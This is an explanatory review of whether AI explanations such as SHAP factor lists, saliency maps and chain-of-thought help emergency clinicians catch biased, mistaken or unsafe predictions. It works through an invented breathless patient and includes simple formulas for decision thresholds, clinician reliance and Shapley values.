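# Explainable AI in emergency care: can explanations help clinicians detect bias, errors and unsafe predictions?

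## What are AI explanations, and where do emergency clinicians meet them?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of methods for explaining why a computer model produced a particular output. In medicine, the output is usually advice to a clinician about a specific patient, such as a risk score, an alert or a suggested diagnosis. Software that gives this advice is called clinical decision support. The explanation may be a short list of influential factors, a coloured patch on a scan, or a paragraph of written reasoning.

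Emergency departments are an obvious place to want AI explanations. Amiot and Potier (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Emergency Medicine*, warn that patients may wait too long for care if an opaque system ranks them as low priority. The hope is that physicians who can see the reasons behind an output will follow it when it is sound and overrule it when it is biased, mistaken or dangerous. Researchers have tested whether physicians can do this, but less often with emergency physicians than with other doctors.

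### Models, predictions and explanations

A model is a mathematical procedure that turns information about a patient into an output. Developers fit it to the records of thousands of past patients whose outcomes they know, adjusting the procedure until its outputs match those outcomes reasonably well. A prediction is the model's output for a new patient, such as a 12% chance of needing intensive care within a day. Predictions can also be about the present, such as "this X-ray shows pneumonia". A language model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, takes in text and produces text, using patterns it has learned from an enormous body of writing.

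Some models are simple enough for a clinician to follow without special tools. *Explainable artificial intelligence in emergency medicine* (Okada et al., 2023) describes a small decision tree for cardiac arrest. The tree splits patients by whether they are younger than 65 and whether their first recorded heart rhythm was ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that an electric shock can sometimes correct. A clinician can trace a 40-year-old with that rhythm down the branches to a predicted survival of 30%. A model like this is interpretable by design, so it needs no separate explanation.

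Many of the more powerful models, by contrast, combine their inputs in so many steps that nobody can follow them by eye, which is why people call them black boxes. To explain such a model, developers use a second procedure that probes the finished model and produces a readable summary of its behaviour. Okada and colleagues find that feature attribution, which assigns each input, such as heart rate, a share of the prediction, is common in emergency medicine. Because the summary is separate from the model, it can describe the model incorrectly.

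Explanations can also cover either a single case or the whole model. An explanation of one case might show that a long ambulance journey lowered the patient's estimated chance of survival. An explanation of the whole model describes its behaviour across all patients. In a worked example from the same review, time to hospital had the largest average influence on predicted survival and sex the smallest. A physician at the bedside mostly wants an explanation of the case, while a hospital deciding whether to keep the tool needs one of the whole model, because some patterns of unfairness can't be seen in any single patient.

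### One patient, from triage to discharge

In an invented example, a 67-year-old woman with chronic lung disease arrives at the emergency department on a winter evening, short of breath. The department has seen her six times this year. She could be having another flare of her lung disease, or she could have pneumonia, heart failure or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs).

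A triage nurse sees the patient first. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* that more than 70% of US emergency departments sort patients with this index. It runs from level I (most urgent) to level V and is based on vital signs and the nurse's judgement. A triage model uses much the same information to suggest a level or estimate the risk that the patient will need critical care. Its explanation, if it gives one, is typically a list of factors such as low oxygen, fast breathing and age. Cheng (2026) reports in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* that nurses who used one such tool identified patients needing critical care more accurately.

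While she waits for a bed, software may be monitoring her for deterioration or for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recalculates her risk as new vital signs and blood results arrive, and sends an alert when the risk crosses a threshold. The alert may list the results that raised her risk above the threshold. Amiot and Potier describe early tests of sepsis detection as promising for getting antibiotics to patients sooner, but say the results varied between populations.

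Then she has a chest X-ray, and perhaps a CT scan. A scan reader is an image model that outputs a finding, such as "pneumonia likely". The finding may come with a saliency map, a heat map marking the image regions that most influenced the output.

By now the physician has examined her and has some blood results. The physician may give the record to a language model and ask for a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain her symptoms. The answer can include a chain-of-thought explanation, a step-by-step written rationale. Of the explanations AI tools might produce during her visit, this one looks most like a colleague's reasoning.

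The last step is disposition, the decision to admit her or send her home. A model may estimate how likely she is to need admission, and a language model may draft her discharge summary from the notes. To check the summary, the physician needs a link from each sentence to the note that supports it, so that they can catch an error such as an invented drug dose before she leaves. A list of influential factors would be little use for this.

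Not all of these tools are in routine use. *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 46 papers on language-processing AI for emergency care and found none that reported clinical use within an emergency department's own workflow. Thirty-five of the papers dealt with diagnosis and assessment, and only five with triage. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a system built on several language models that has since run for four weeks in a busy emergency department, where physicians opened it less often as their shifts went on.

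### How good the AI is at emergency diagnosis

The best-known evidence comes from a study by Peter Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* on 30 April 2026. One of its experiments used the real records of 76 emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, all of whom were admitted to a ward or intensive care. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (Panthagani, 2026) describes the design. The researchers divided each record into what staff knew at triage, after the emergency physician's evaluation, and at admission. At each stage, OpenAI's o1 model and two internal medicine physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) explains that two other doctors scored the lists without knowing which came from the AI.

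At triage, o1's list contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two physicians. Of the 76 patients, that is about 51 for o1 and 42 and 38 for the physicians. These figures appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, a collection of comments from outside scientists. The gap was widest at triage, when o1 and the physicians had the least information, and Panthagani finds no difference by the point of admission.

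This is an impressive result on messy, real records, and it came from a model that newer ones have since replaced. Current models would more plausibly score above 67% on the same cases than below it. But the comparison doesn't directly measure how AI performs against emergency physicians, because none took part. NPR corrected a headline on this point, according to the note under WRVO's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The model also worked only from text that other people had gathered, and did not examine patients or order tests.

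Two further objections concern safety. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, whom the Science Media Centre consulted, points out that the study does not analyze where or for whom the model fails. Its errors could cluster among elderly patients or people who do not speak English, and the average would hide this. Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, objects to how the study scores diagnoses. An emergency physician who can list five diagnoses for a patient with chest pain will list the conditions that could kill, even when heartburn is more likely. That list scores badly if the patient turns out to have heartburn, although it covered the dangerous possibilities. She would rather know how often the AI misses a deadly diagnosis.

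Still, an explanation for a model this accurate has to help physicians tell its individual good outputs from its bad ones. They could ignore a model that was usually wrong and lose little, but this one may be right more often than they are, so distrusting all its outputs can also harm patients.

### What is different about emergency work

The physician has to do that sorting with very little information. A fever may be seasonal flu or sepsis (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026), and at triage the two can look alike. Srirag and colleagues found that researchers often evaluate triage models on records completed later in the visit. These records contain facts the triage nurse did not have, so published accuracy figures can overstate how well the models would perform at triage.

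Emergency clinicians also have little time. Many departments aim to decide each patient's disposition within four hours of arrival, and Okada and colleagues note that clinicians may have no time during a resuscitation to work out how a model behaves. Emergency physicians are also interrupted an average of 9.7 times an hour, compared with 3.9 for primary care physicians, according to figures in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*.

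Evidence on how much harm interruptions do is mixed. Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018), in *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions*, observed emergency physicians at work and linked interruptions and multitasking to more prescribing errors. The three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* found no such effect on diagnosis. Interruptions may harm small, exact tasks more than judgement. Checking an AI's explanation involves some of both, but neither study tested it.

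The two possible mistakes also do very unequal harm. Undertriage, giving a patient a lower urgency than their condition warrants, delays care and raises the risk of death. Overtriage uses up beds and staff that someone else may need. Sax and colleagues studied 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian hospitals where nurses did the triage without AI. They estimated that 3.3% of visits involved undertriage and 28.9% overtriage, and that the process identified only 66% of critically ill patients. Any triage model should be compared with that record rather than with perfect triage.

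Decision analysts have a formula for this imbalance, which Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, take from work that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1980:

p* = Harm / (Harm + Benefit)

Harm is the damage from treating someone who does not have the disease, Benefit is the gain from treating someone who does, and p* is the probability above which treatment is the better choice. If the benefit of treating a pulmonary embolism is 19 times the harm of treating someone who does not have one, p* is 1/20, or 5%. When a model gives the breathless woman a 6% risk of a clot, her physician should treat her, and a tool that labels that risk "low" gives bad advice even though the probability is sound. Explaining how the model arrived at 6% would not reveal the error, which is in the cut-off.

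Language models may handle such trade-offs poorly. Liu and colleagues told four models how much worse a missed case of diabetes was than a false alarm, varying the ratio and the phrasing. The outputs shifted in the right direction for both kinds of error, and in the right order, in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and phrasing. The models were small or medium-sized and from older families, and the task was not an emergency, so the result gives more reason to test current systems than to judge them.

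### Three kinds of fault

A random error is not tied to any type of patient. The breathless woman moves during her X-ray, the image blurs, and the scan reader misses a small pneumonia that it would have caught on a sharper one.

A systematic bias pushes errors in the same direction for a whole group. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports an experiment by Philip Jarrett and colleagues that is relevant to this woman's case. They paired real emergency patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked language models which should go first. With neutral information, the models chose the right patient well above chance. The researchers then added one detail to the summary of the patient who had deteriorated. Describing that patient as a frequent visitor switched the choice to the wrong person in up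 to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording was more harmful than neutral wording of the same fact. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift, though many people would have expected one. The size of the effects varied considerably between models, and choosing between two patients is simpler than ordering a full waiting room.

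An unsafe recommendation is one that would cause serious harm if a clinician followed it, such as advice to send the woman home with an untreated clot. It is defined by its consequence, whatever the cause, so it overlaps with both random error and bias. An error such as misreading an X-ray of a bruised toe may hurt nobody. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underestimated the urgency of written emergency cases, including respiratory failure, up to 52% of the time. Such errors are dangerous even if they affect every group of patients equally.

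### Faithfulness, plausibility and reliance

Whether an explanation can reveal any of these faults depends first on its faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what the model actually computed. Suppose the triage model gives the woman a low priority because of her six earlier visits, but the explanation lists "normal heart rate" as the main reason. This explanation is unfaithful, but it is convincing because a normal heart rate is a reasonable basis for letting someone wait. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a clinician, whether or not it is faithful. A faithful explanation would have listed "six visits this year", which is such a poor reason for low priority that it could have alerted the clinician to the model's error.

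Clinicians at the bedside can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, because measuring its faithfulness means running tests on the model. They also seem to care most about plausibility. Okada and colleagues describe interviews with clinicians about a tool that predicted deterioration in intensive care patients after a brain haemorrhage. The clinicians did not find the feature attributions supplied by its developers much help in understanding or trusting the model, and looked instead for a rationale that fitted the physiology and their own experience.

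Clinicians can misuse AI advice in two ways. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, as when a language model leaves pulmonary embolism off its list of possible diagnoses and the physician stops looking for it. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as when a physician mistakes a correct sepsis alert for another false alarm and the patient gets antibiotics two hours late. Okada and colleagues discuss a trial of software that analyzed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The trial did not show a benefit, which may be partly due to under-reliance, since its researchers suggested that some dispatchers distrusted alerts that came without a reason.

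Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without looking for contrary evidence. For example, the scan reader reports no clot, so the physician never opens the images or asks about the woman's swollen calf. This does no harm when the AI is right. A physician without automation bias can still over-rely on the AI if they check its output, read the explanation carefully, and find it plausible even though it is unfaithful.

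## Why might an explanation help a clinician catch a wrong prediction?

Advocates of explanations hope that a triage nurse will raise the breathless woman's priority after seeing that the AI ranked her low mainly because of "six visits this year". Several things have to go right for that to happen, and even then a department may make fewer correct decisions overall, because clinicians who have learned to doubt the AI may also doubt it when it is right.

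### The advocates' case

Okada and colleagues, in *Explainable artificial intelligence in emergency medicine*, give four reasons for wanting explanations: justification, control, improvement and discovery. Justification means being able to tell a patient or family why a model's output should be considered in a decision. Improvement means that developers might notice a model relies heavily on a variable that hospitals record inconsistently, and then drop or standardise it. The example of discovery comes from research on a cardiac arrest treatment in which a machine takes over the circulation. A model linked creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, to patients' outcomes, which led to a new score that includes it.

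An explanation can give a clinician some control over a model's errors by showing which factors drove a prediction. Okada and colleagues imagine a patient whom the model unexpectedly gives a poor chance of a good outcome, mainly because of ethnicity or socioeconomic status. A clinician who sees this in the explanation might suspect discrimination in the training data and disregard the prediction. They don't report a real case in which a clinician caught a bias this way.

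Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, make a fuller argument for medicine in general by comparing AI with laboratory tests. Doctors know the chemistry behind a blood test, but nobody can explain why an individual result came out as it did. Developers of an AI tool can often explain both how the tool works and why it made a particular prediction, so a physician can look for signs that the prediction is wrong, such as an odd pattern of values in someone unlike the patients in the training data. When the physician and the AI disagree, the physician can also examine the explanation as well as the prediction.

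Amann and colleagues expect explanations to help mostly with systematic errors, and much less with random ones. They don't explain why, but the reason is fairly intuitive. A model that marks down frequent visitors uses the number of visits as an input, and a good explanation can list that input. But when the scan-reading model misses the pneumonia in the woman's blurred X-ray, it may have processed the image much as it processes any other, so its heat map may look like one for a correct reading.

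This division has exceptions. If a nurse types a heart rate of 58 instead of 158, the mistake is random, but an explanation that lists "normal heart rate" as a reason for low priority would look clearly wrong to anyone taking the patient's pulse. And if a bias works through an innocent-looking input, the explanation may look normal.

The clearest example in the paper involves developers. A model at Mount Sinai hospital was very good at identifying high-risk patients from their X-rays but did badly elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used for its high-risk intensive care patients. Researchers call this a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no sound clinical link to it. Amann and colleagues argue that explanation methods let developers find such faults before a tool reaches patients. That seems right, but developers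 can compare explanations for thousands of images over several weeks, while a physician usually has only a few minutes with one image.

### What has to go right at the bedside

Spelled out, the claim that explanations help clinicians catch errors has six parts:

1. The fault is of a kind that leaves a trace in an explanation.
2. The explanation is faithful, so the trace actually appears.
3. The clinician looks at the explanation.
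4. The clinician recognises the trace as a sign of error.
5. The clinician changes the decision.
6. The clinician does not reject good advice more often as a result.

The first five conditions concern a single wrong prediction, and their probabilities multiply. If each held 80% of the time when the earlier ones did, explanations would help clinicians catch about a third of wrong predictions (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% figure is invented and probably too high for a crowded department.

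Some faults don't show up in an explanation. If nobody has entered the woman's swollen calf into the record, the model can't use it and a list of influential factors can't include it. The list won't reveal a badly chosen cut-off for "low risk" either. But Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that a physician may distrust a prediction because the explanation presents a laboratory result as harmless when the physician finds it worrying.

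The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that explanations produced by a second procedure must be wrong somewhere, since a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make that model unnecessary. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an approximation can still be useful. It notes that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, yet other people rely on them. According to the paper, what matters is whether the physician gains a functional understanding, such as being able to predict how the output would change if the inputs did.

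Rudin is right that a short explanation leaves something out, but the omitted part may not matter. An explanation of the low triage priority can simplify a great deal and still be useful, as long as it includes the six visits.

Amann and colleagues concede that physicians will rarely have time to analyze in depth why they and an AI disagree. They see this as an argument for explanations, because a prediction without an explanation gives a hurried physician even less to go on. But the lack of time also suggests that many explanations will go unread. Disagreement prompts a physician to look at the explanation, so a physician who makes the same mistake as the model has no obvious reason to open it.

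To see that a reason is bad, a clinician needs knowledge that did not come from the AI. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 papers, includes the argument that a clinician with no other information for choosing a treatment can't assess the AI's explanation either, and so has to rely on evidence of how well the tool performs, as with any black box. Triage is close to this situation, since the nurse has little more than vital signs, a complaint and a look at the patient. Clinicians' own biases can also keep them from recognizing a bad reason. A nurse who already suspects frequent visitors of exaggerating will accept "six visits this year" as a good reason for low priority.

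**Changing the decision.** *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. A nurse who finds the explanation strange but leaves the woman where she is meets only the first part of this definition.

### The case of the Copenhagen dispatchers

The trial of cardiac arrest alerts for emergency dispatchers shows how hard it can be to identify which step failed when an alert system doesn't help. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) examines the system in detail. Copenhagen's dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests from the call alone. In a study of past calls, the software recognised more, sometimes minutes earlier. Yet the trial showed no benefit, and dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts.

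The software did not show which part of the conversation had triggered an alert or how confident the model was. Amann, Vetter and colleagues suggest highlighting the words that most influenced the alert, so that a dispatcher could see whether a phrase they had dismissed became relevant later in the call. The display would have to be very simple because time is short, and survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without chest compressions. They argue that without any explanation the dispatcher can only comply or refuse, and they doubt that such a tool *supports* a decision at all. They even say that patients might do better if dispatchers were left out of the decision.

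The trial did not test explanations, however, so it can't show that they would have helped. The system also produced many false alarms, so dispatchers could have learned to ignore it with or without highlighted words. The 2022 paper is therefore more cautious than the 2020 one, which called explainability necessary. It concludes that each tool needs its own assessment, that developers must validate the explanations as well as the predictions, and that explanations do not replace clinical validation.

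### Can an explanation justify a single decision?

The best-known critics, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, went further, arguing in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot justify individual decisions. They said it matters more to validate a model carefully by testing how well it performs on new patients. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the objection, explanations can be useful in aggregate but not for one patient. For example, an auditor with explanations for 10,000 visits can see that the model gives frequent visitors lower scores, but a clinician with one explanation often can't tell whether it is sensible and relies on unsupported intuition.

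The critics also distinguish explaining an output from justifying it. A model might label the woman's illness as pneumonia because of her fever, her cough and a shadow on the X-ray. Even if those reasons are sound and the explanation is perfectly faithful, she may still have a clot. Hatherley and colleagues accept this, but note that the same is true of all explanations, including those doctors give each other. They think an explanation can still be one piece of evidence for a decision, alongside information about the tool's reliability, training data and known weaknesses.

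Cinà and colleagues answer that the objection applies mostly to images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so when a heat map highlights a kidney, the physician can't know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. But entries in a health record, such as glucose and body mass index, have clear meanings, and a clinician can consider whether they are sensible grounds for the prediction.

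This reply is only partly convincing, because a clinician may know what an input means without knowing how much it should count. If an explanation gives ethnicity as the main reason for a poor prognosis, the clinician should be suspicious at almost any weight. But if a model gives low oxygen half the weight it deserves, the explanation will still list low oxygen, which is a sensible reason, and few people could tell by looking that the weight is too low.

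Cinà and colleagues say that critics pose a false choice between validation and explanations, since hospitals can demand both thorough testing and explanations. They add that clinical trials are slow and expensive and often include unrepresentative patients, so it helps if explanations let developers discard an implausible model before a trial begins. Perhaps the strongest point on their side is that validation can show that a tool is wrong for 20 patients in 100 without identifying the 20, so the physician still has to decide whether to trust each prediction. Experiments are needed to show whether explanations help with that decision, and the review of 34 papers cites recent findings that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

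The two camps agree more than their papers' titles suggest. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), whose many authors include Ghassemi, argues for having experts verify AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of trying to win users' trust with after-the-fact explanations. But its criticism does not extend to models that are interpretable by design, and it accepts that explanation tools are useful for debugging. Both sides can therefore agree that developers should use explanations to look for faults, but they disagree about whether a single explanation helps a clinician judge a prediction for a single patient.

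### Catching more errors can lower accuracy

The last part of the chain, that clinicians don't reject more good advice, is easy to forget because it concerns the patients for whom the AI was right. A simple formula brings them back in:

A = (1 − e)a + er

A is the share of decisions that are correct, e is the AI's error rate, a is the share of correct advice that clinicians follow, and r is the share of wrong advice that they reject. The formula assumes that clinicians decide wrongly whenever they reject correct advice and correctly whenever they reject wrong advice. This assumption holds for a yes-or-no question with one correct answer, but it can fail at triage, where a nurse who rightly rejects level IV may choose level III for a patient who needs level II.

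Take 100 invented patients and an AI that is wrong about 20 of them. Explanations make the clinicians more sceptical:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 72 | 66 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 80 |

In the formula, a falls from 0.9 to 0.825 and r rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so A goes from 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82 to 0.66 + 0.14 = 0.80. With the explanations, the clinicians catch four more errors but reject six more pieces of good advice, which leaves them no more accurate than if they had followed the AI every time. The explanations would still look successful in a study that counted only caught errors.

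Explanations can also help people accept correct recommendations without helping them reject wrong ones. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants seemed to follow more correct recommendations but reject fewer wrong ones when they saw explanations, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends reporting responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately.

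Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, but mistakes in an emergency department are rarely equally harmful. Let W be the harm from each case of following wrong advice and R the harm from each case of rejecting right advice. Total harm in the example is 10W + 8R without explanations and 6W + 14R with them. The explanations therefore reduce harm when 4W > 6R, meaning that following wrong advice is more than 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. A department could then reasonably prefer the explanations even though they lower accuracy.

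Whether the ratio exceeds 1.5 depends on what the tool advises. Suppose, as before, that leaving a clot untreated does 19 times as much harm as treating someone who has none. If the advice in all 100 cases is "no clot", wrongly following it does 19 units of harm and wrongly rejecting it does 1, so the explanations cut total harm from 198 units to 128. If the advice is always "clot", those values are reversed, and the same explanations raise total harm from 162 to 272. Copenhagen's dispatchers are in much the same position as physicians with the "clot" tool, because ignoring a true alert can lead to a death, while following a false one usually means asking a few more questions. Explanations would help there mainly by persuading dispatchers to follow more of the correct alerts.

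Whether explanations are worth having also depends on the AI's error rate. Suppose a better model is wrong about only 5 patients in 100, and explanations shift a and r by the same amounts as before. Clinicians now catch one more error but reject about seven more good recommendations, so following wrong advice would have to be about seven times as harmful as rejecting good advice to justify the explanations. As models improve, explanations that make clinicians more sceptical of all advice become harder to justify, while those that help them identify the few wrong outputs become more valuable.

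## What can explanations of triage and risk scores reveal, and what do they miss?

An explanation can help a clinician pick out the few wrong outputs only if it looks different when the output is wrong. For triage and risk scores, whether it looks different depends on where the fault lies and how the software produces the list of influential factors.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, now a widely used feature attribution method. SHAP is based on a method from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1951 for dividing a team's winnings fairly. Each member gets the amount they add on joining, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the team and the predicted risk as the winnings.

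Take an invented model that predicts whether a patient will need intensive care within a day. It has two inputs, heart rate and lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissues get too little oxygen. For the breathless woman it gives these risks:

| Inputs available to the model | Predicted risk |
|---|---:|
| Neither | 10% |
| Lactate only | 20% |
| Heart rate only | 14% |
| Both | 34% |

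If lactate comes first, it adds 10 percentage points and heart rate then adds 14. If heart rate comes first, it adds 4 points and lactate then adds 20. The average for lactate is (10 + 20)/2 = 15 points, and for heart rate it is (14 + 4)/2 = 9 points. These averages add up to 24 points, the gap between 10% and 34%.

The general formula does the same for any number of inputs:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

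Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only those inputs are available. The last bracket is the change in the prediction when input i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orders of the n inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, both fractions are 1/2.

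Thirty inputs can form more than a billion sets, so software usually estimates the contributions from a sample of them. Most models also can't run with a value missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. The 10% in the example is the average prediction when SHAP fills in both inputs this way.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only contributions of this additive kind that meet three conditions: the contributions add up to the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and an input's contribution does not fall if developers change the model so that the input adds more.

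Lactate alone adds 10 points and heart rate alone adds 4, but the model adds another 10 when it has both. SHAP splits those 10 equally, so a clinician who sees "+15" for lactate and "+9" for heart rate can't tell that much of the risk comes from the combination.

Arnaud, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Clinical Interpretation of an Explainable AI Model*, applied SHAP to a neural network from a hospital in Amiens, France, that uses emergency triage data to predict whether the hospital will admit a patient. For one 79-year-old, the explanation started from a baseline of 37.8% and added 11 points for an urgent triage grade, 10 for age and 12 for "general physical deterioration". Two emergency physicians agreed that this made clinical sense.

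However, both physicians had helped develop the model, and they reviewed only two individual cases, a correctly predicted admission and a correctly predicted discharge. The model was wrong for about a quarter of the patients in the test data, but nobody checked whether its explanations for those patients looked different.

### Which faults show up in the list

The table sorts six faults by what a SHAP list for the breathless woman would show.

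| Fault | What the list shows | Can a clinician see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate of 80 typed as 180 | "Heart rate 180" near the top | Yes, by taking her pulse |
| Swollen calf never recorded | The same factors as for someone with normal calves | No |
| Lactate result six hours old | "Lactate" with its usual contribution | Only if the display gives the time |
| Wrong labels in the training data | Sensible-looking factors | Rarely |
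| Poor calibration | Contributions that add up to the wrong risk | No |
| Patient unlike the training data | Familiar factors | Sometimes, if the clinician knows what is unusual |

Explanations help most with the typing error. Suppose the heart rate in the worked example should have been 80. The list shows "heart rate 180: +9 points", and a nurse taking the woman's pulse can tell that the value is wrong. For a clinician with one minute, checking the top few values against the patient is probably the best use of a SHAP list.

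Automatic filters would not necessarily catch this error. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage* (2026) describes a Korean model whose developers removed impossible values, such as heart rates above 300 or below 0. That filter would keep a rate of 180, as it should, because some emergency patients do have heart rates that high. On the triage scale used in Amiens, a rate of 180 alone puts a patient in the most urgent level.

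Without any heart rate, the woman's predicted risk is 20%, so the mistyped value raised it by about 14 points. The contribution of 9 points therefore doesn't measure the full effect of the typing error.

An error in the other direction, such as typing 80 when her heart rate is 130, is more dangerous and harder to spot. Lundberg and Lee show that in a simple weighted sum of independent inputs, an input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. A falsely normal value therefore contributes almost nothing. A display of the top five factors may leave it out, and the clinician would have to notice that heart rate was missing.

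The contributions add up to exactly 24 points even without the swollen calf, because they account for the model's prediction, not the woman's actual risk. The exact total can make an explanation that omits the calf look complete.

*Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026) suggests that an explanation may change little when information is missing. It compared models given a full set of hospital data, vital signs and blood tests, or only the few measurements available in a mass-casualty incident. Breathing, oxygen and alertness dominated the SHAP results each time. This is reassuring, because the models did not start to depend on something odd when the blood tests were removed. But the explanation for the model with the fewest inputs would not show a clinician that kidney function or haemoglobin was missing.

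When software fills in a missing value before the model runs, the explanation can list a measurement that nobody took. For example, it could show "normal oxygen: −5 points" for a patient whose oxygen nobody measured. SHAP assigns zero credit to an absent input, but it treats a filled-in value like any other. The Amiens developers replaced missing values with zero or a normal value, partly because they thought physicians would find this easier to understand than a statistical estimate. The Korean developers used the median.

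*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) calls this phantom attribution, meaning credit for an input that carries no observed information. Filling in missing values can also change which factors seem to matter. In *Mission imputable*, it changed the ranking of factors for a model that predicted deterioration but not for one that detected COVID-19. A display could prevent the worst misunderstandings by marking each value as measured or filled in.

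Old data raise a similar problem, because a lactate result from six hours ago gets the same contribution as one from ten minutes ago. If the woman has had fluids and oxygen since then, the prediction may be out of date, and clinicians could tell only if the time of the result appeared beside the value.

For developers, explanations are more useful for finding inputs that may be recorded too late for an early prediction. *Interpretable admission-stage machine learning for early Sepsis-3 identification in the emergency department* (Cantaş Türkiş and Varol, 2026) discusses an earlier sepsis model built on the same Swedish patients. A positive blood culture was among that model's most influential inputs, but a culture usually takes a day or more to grow, so a physician seeing a new arrival wouldn't have the result. In *Can Physician Expertise Improve Machine Learning Identification of Delirium?*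 (2026), SHAP showed that a variable based on a delirium diagnosis code was among the strongest predictors. The paper concludes that the model is better at detecting delirium than at giving early warning of it. Anyone who knows when each item enters the record could find this kind of problem from an explanation of the whole model.

Wrong training labels are much harder to find this way. The Korean model learned from the triage levels that nurses and physicians had assigned, not from what later happened to the patients. If staff had routinely assigned frequent visitors too low an urgency, the model would have learned to do the same. The study's 21.7% undertriage figure covers cases where the model chose a lower urgency than staff did, so it leaves out any mistakes the model shared with them.

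Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020) tested this kind of fault directly, though with pictures of birds and dogs. They swapped the labels on 10% of the training images and compared the explanations for those images with those from a correctly trained model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the explanation methods. The explanations also looked similar in some tests on images of a kind the model had not been trained on, even though they ranked the pixels very differently.

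A triage explanation lists far fewer items than an image has pixels, so these results may not carry over exactly. But a patient unlike the training data can easily get an ordinary-looking list. For example, a model trained without any malaria cases might give a traveller with early malaria a low risk score and list normal blood pressure and oxygen as the reasons. Both reasons are true and sound sensible. A physician who has asked about the trip may distrust the score because of the trip, not because of the explanation.

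Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a model gives 100 patients a 34% risk of needing intensive care, about 34 of them should need it. If only 15 do, the model is badly calibrated, but the contributions in its explanation ("lactate +15, heart rate +9") still sum correctly. For example, the delirium model's SHAP results looked clinically reasonable, but the model underestimated how common delirium was in both phases of the study.

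The Amiens model may have the opposite problem. Every explanation starts from the model's average output, which was 37.8%, but the hospital admitted 32.8% of the patients in the study. Unless the patients used to calculate that average were unusual, the model overestimated admissions by about five percentage points on average. A clinician would have to compare the average output with the hospital's records to see this, and would have no reason to do so from a list of factors alone.

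People may still accept a faulty model even when an explanation reveals the fault. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people, who were not acting as clinicians, whether they would recommend selling various models that identify dog breeds. One model relied on the background of the photograph, and the explanations showed this. Most participants noticed that the explanations highlighted an unexpected area, but some still recommended the model. They rejected other faulty models mainly because they could see that the predicted breed was wrong, but the right answer is rarely that obvious at triage.

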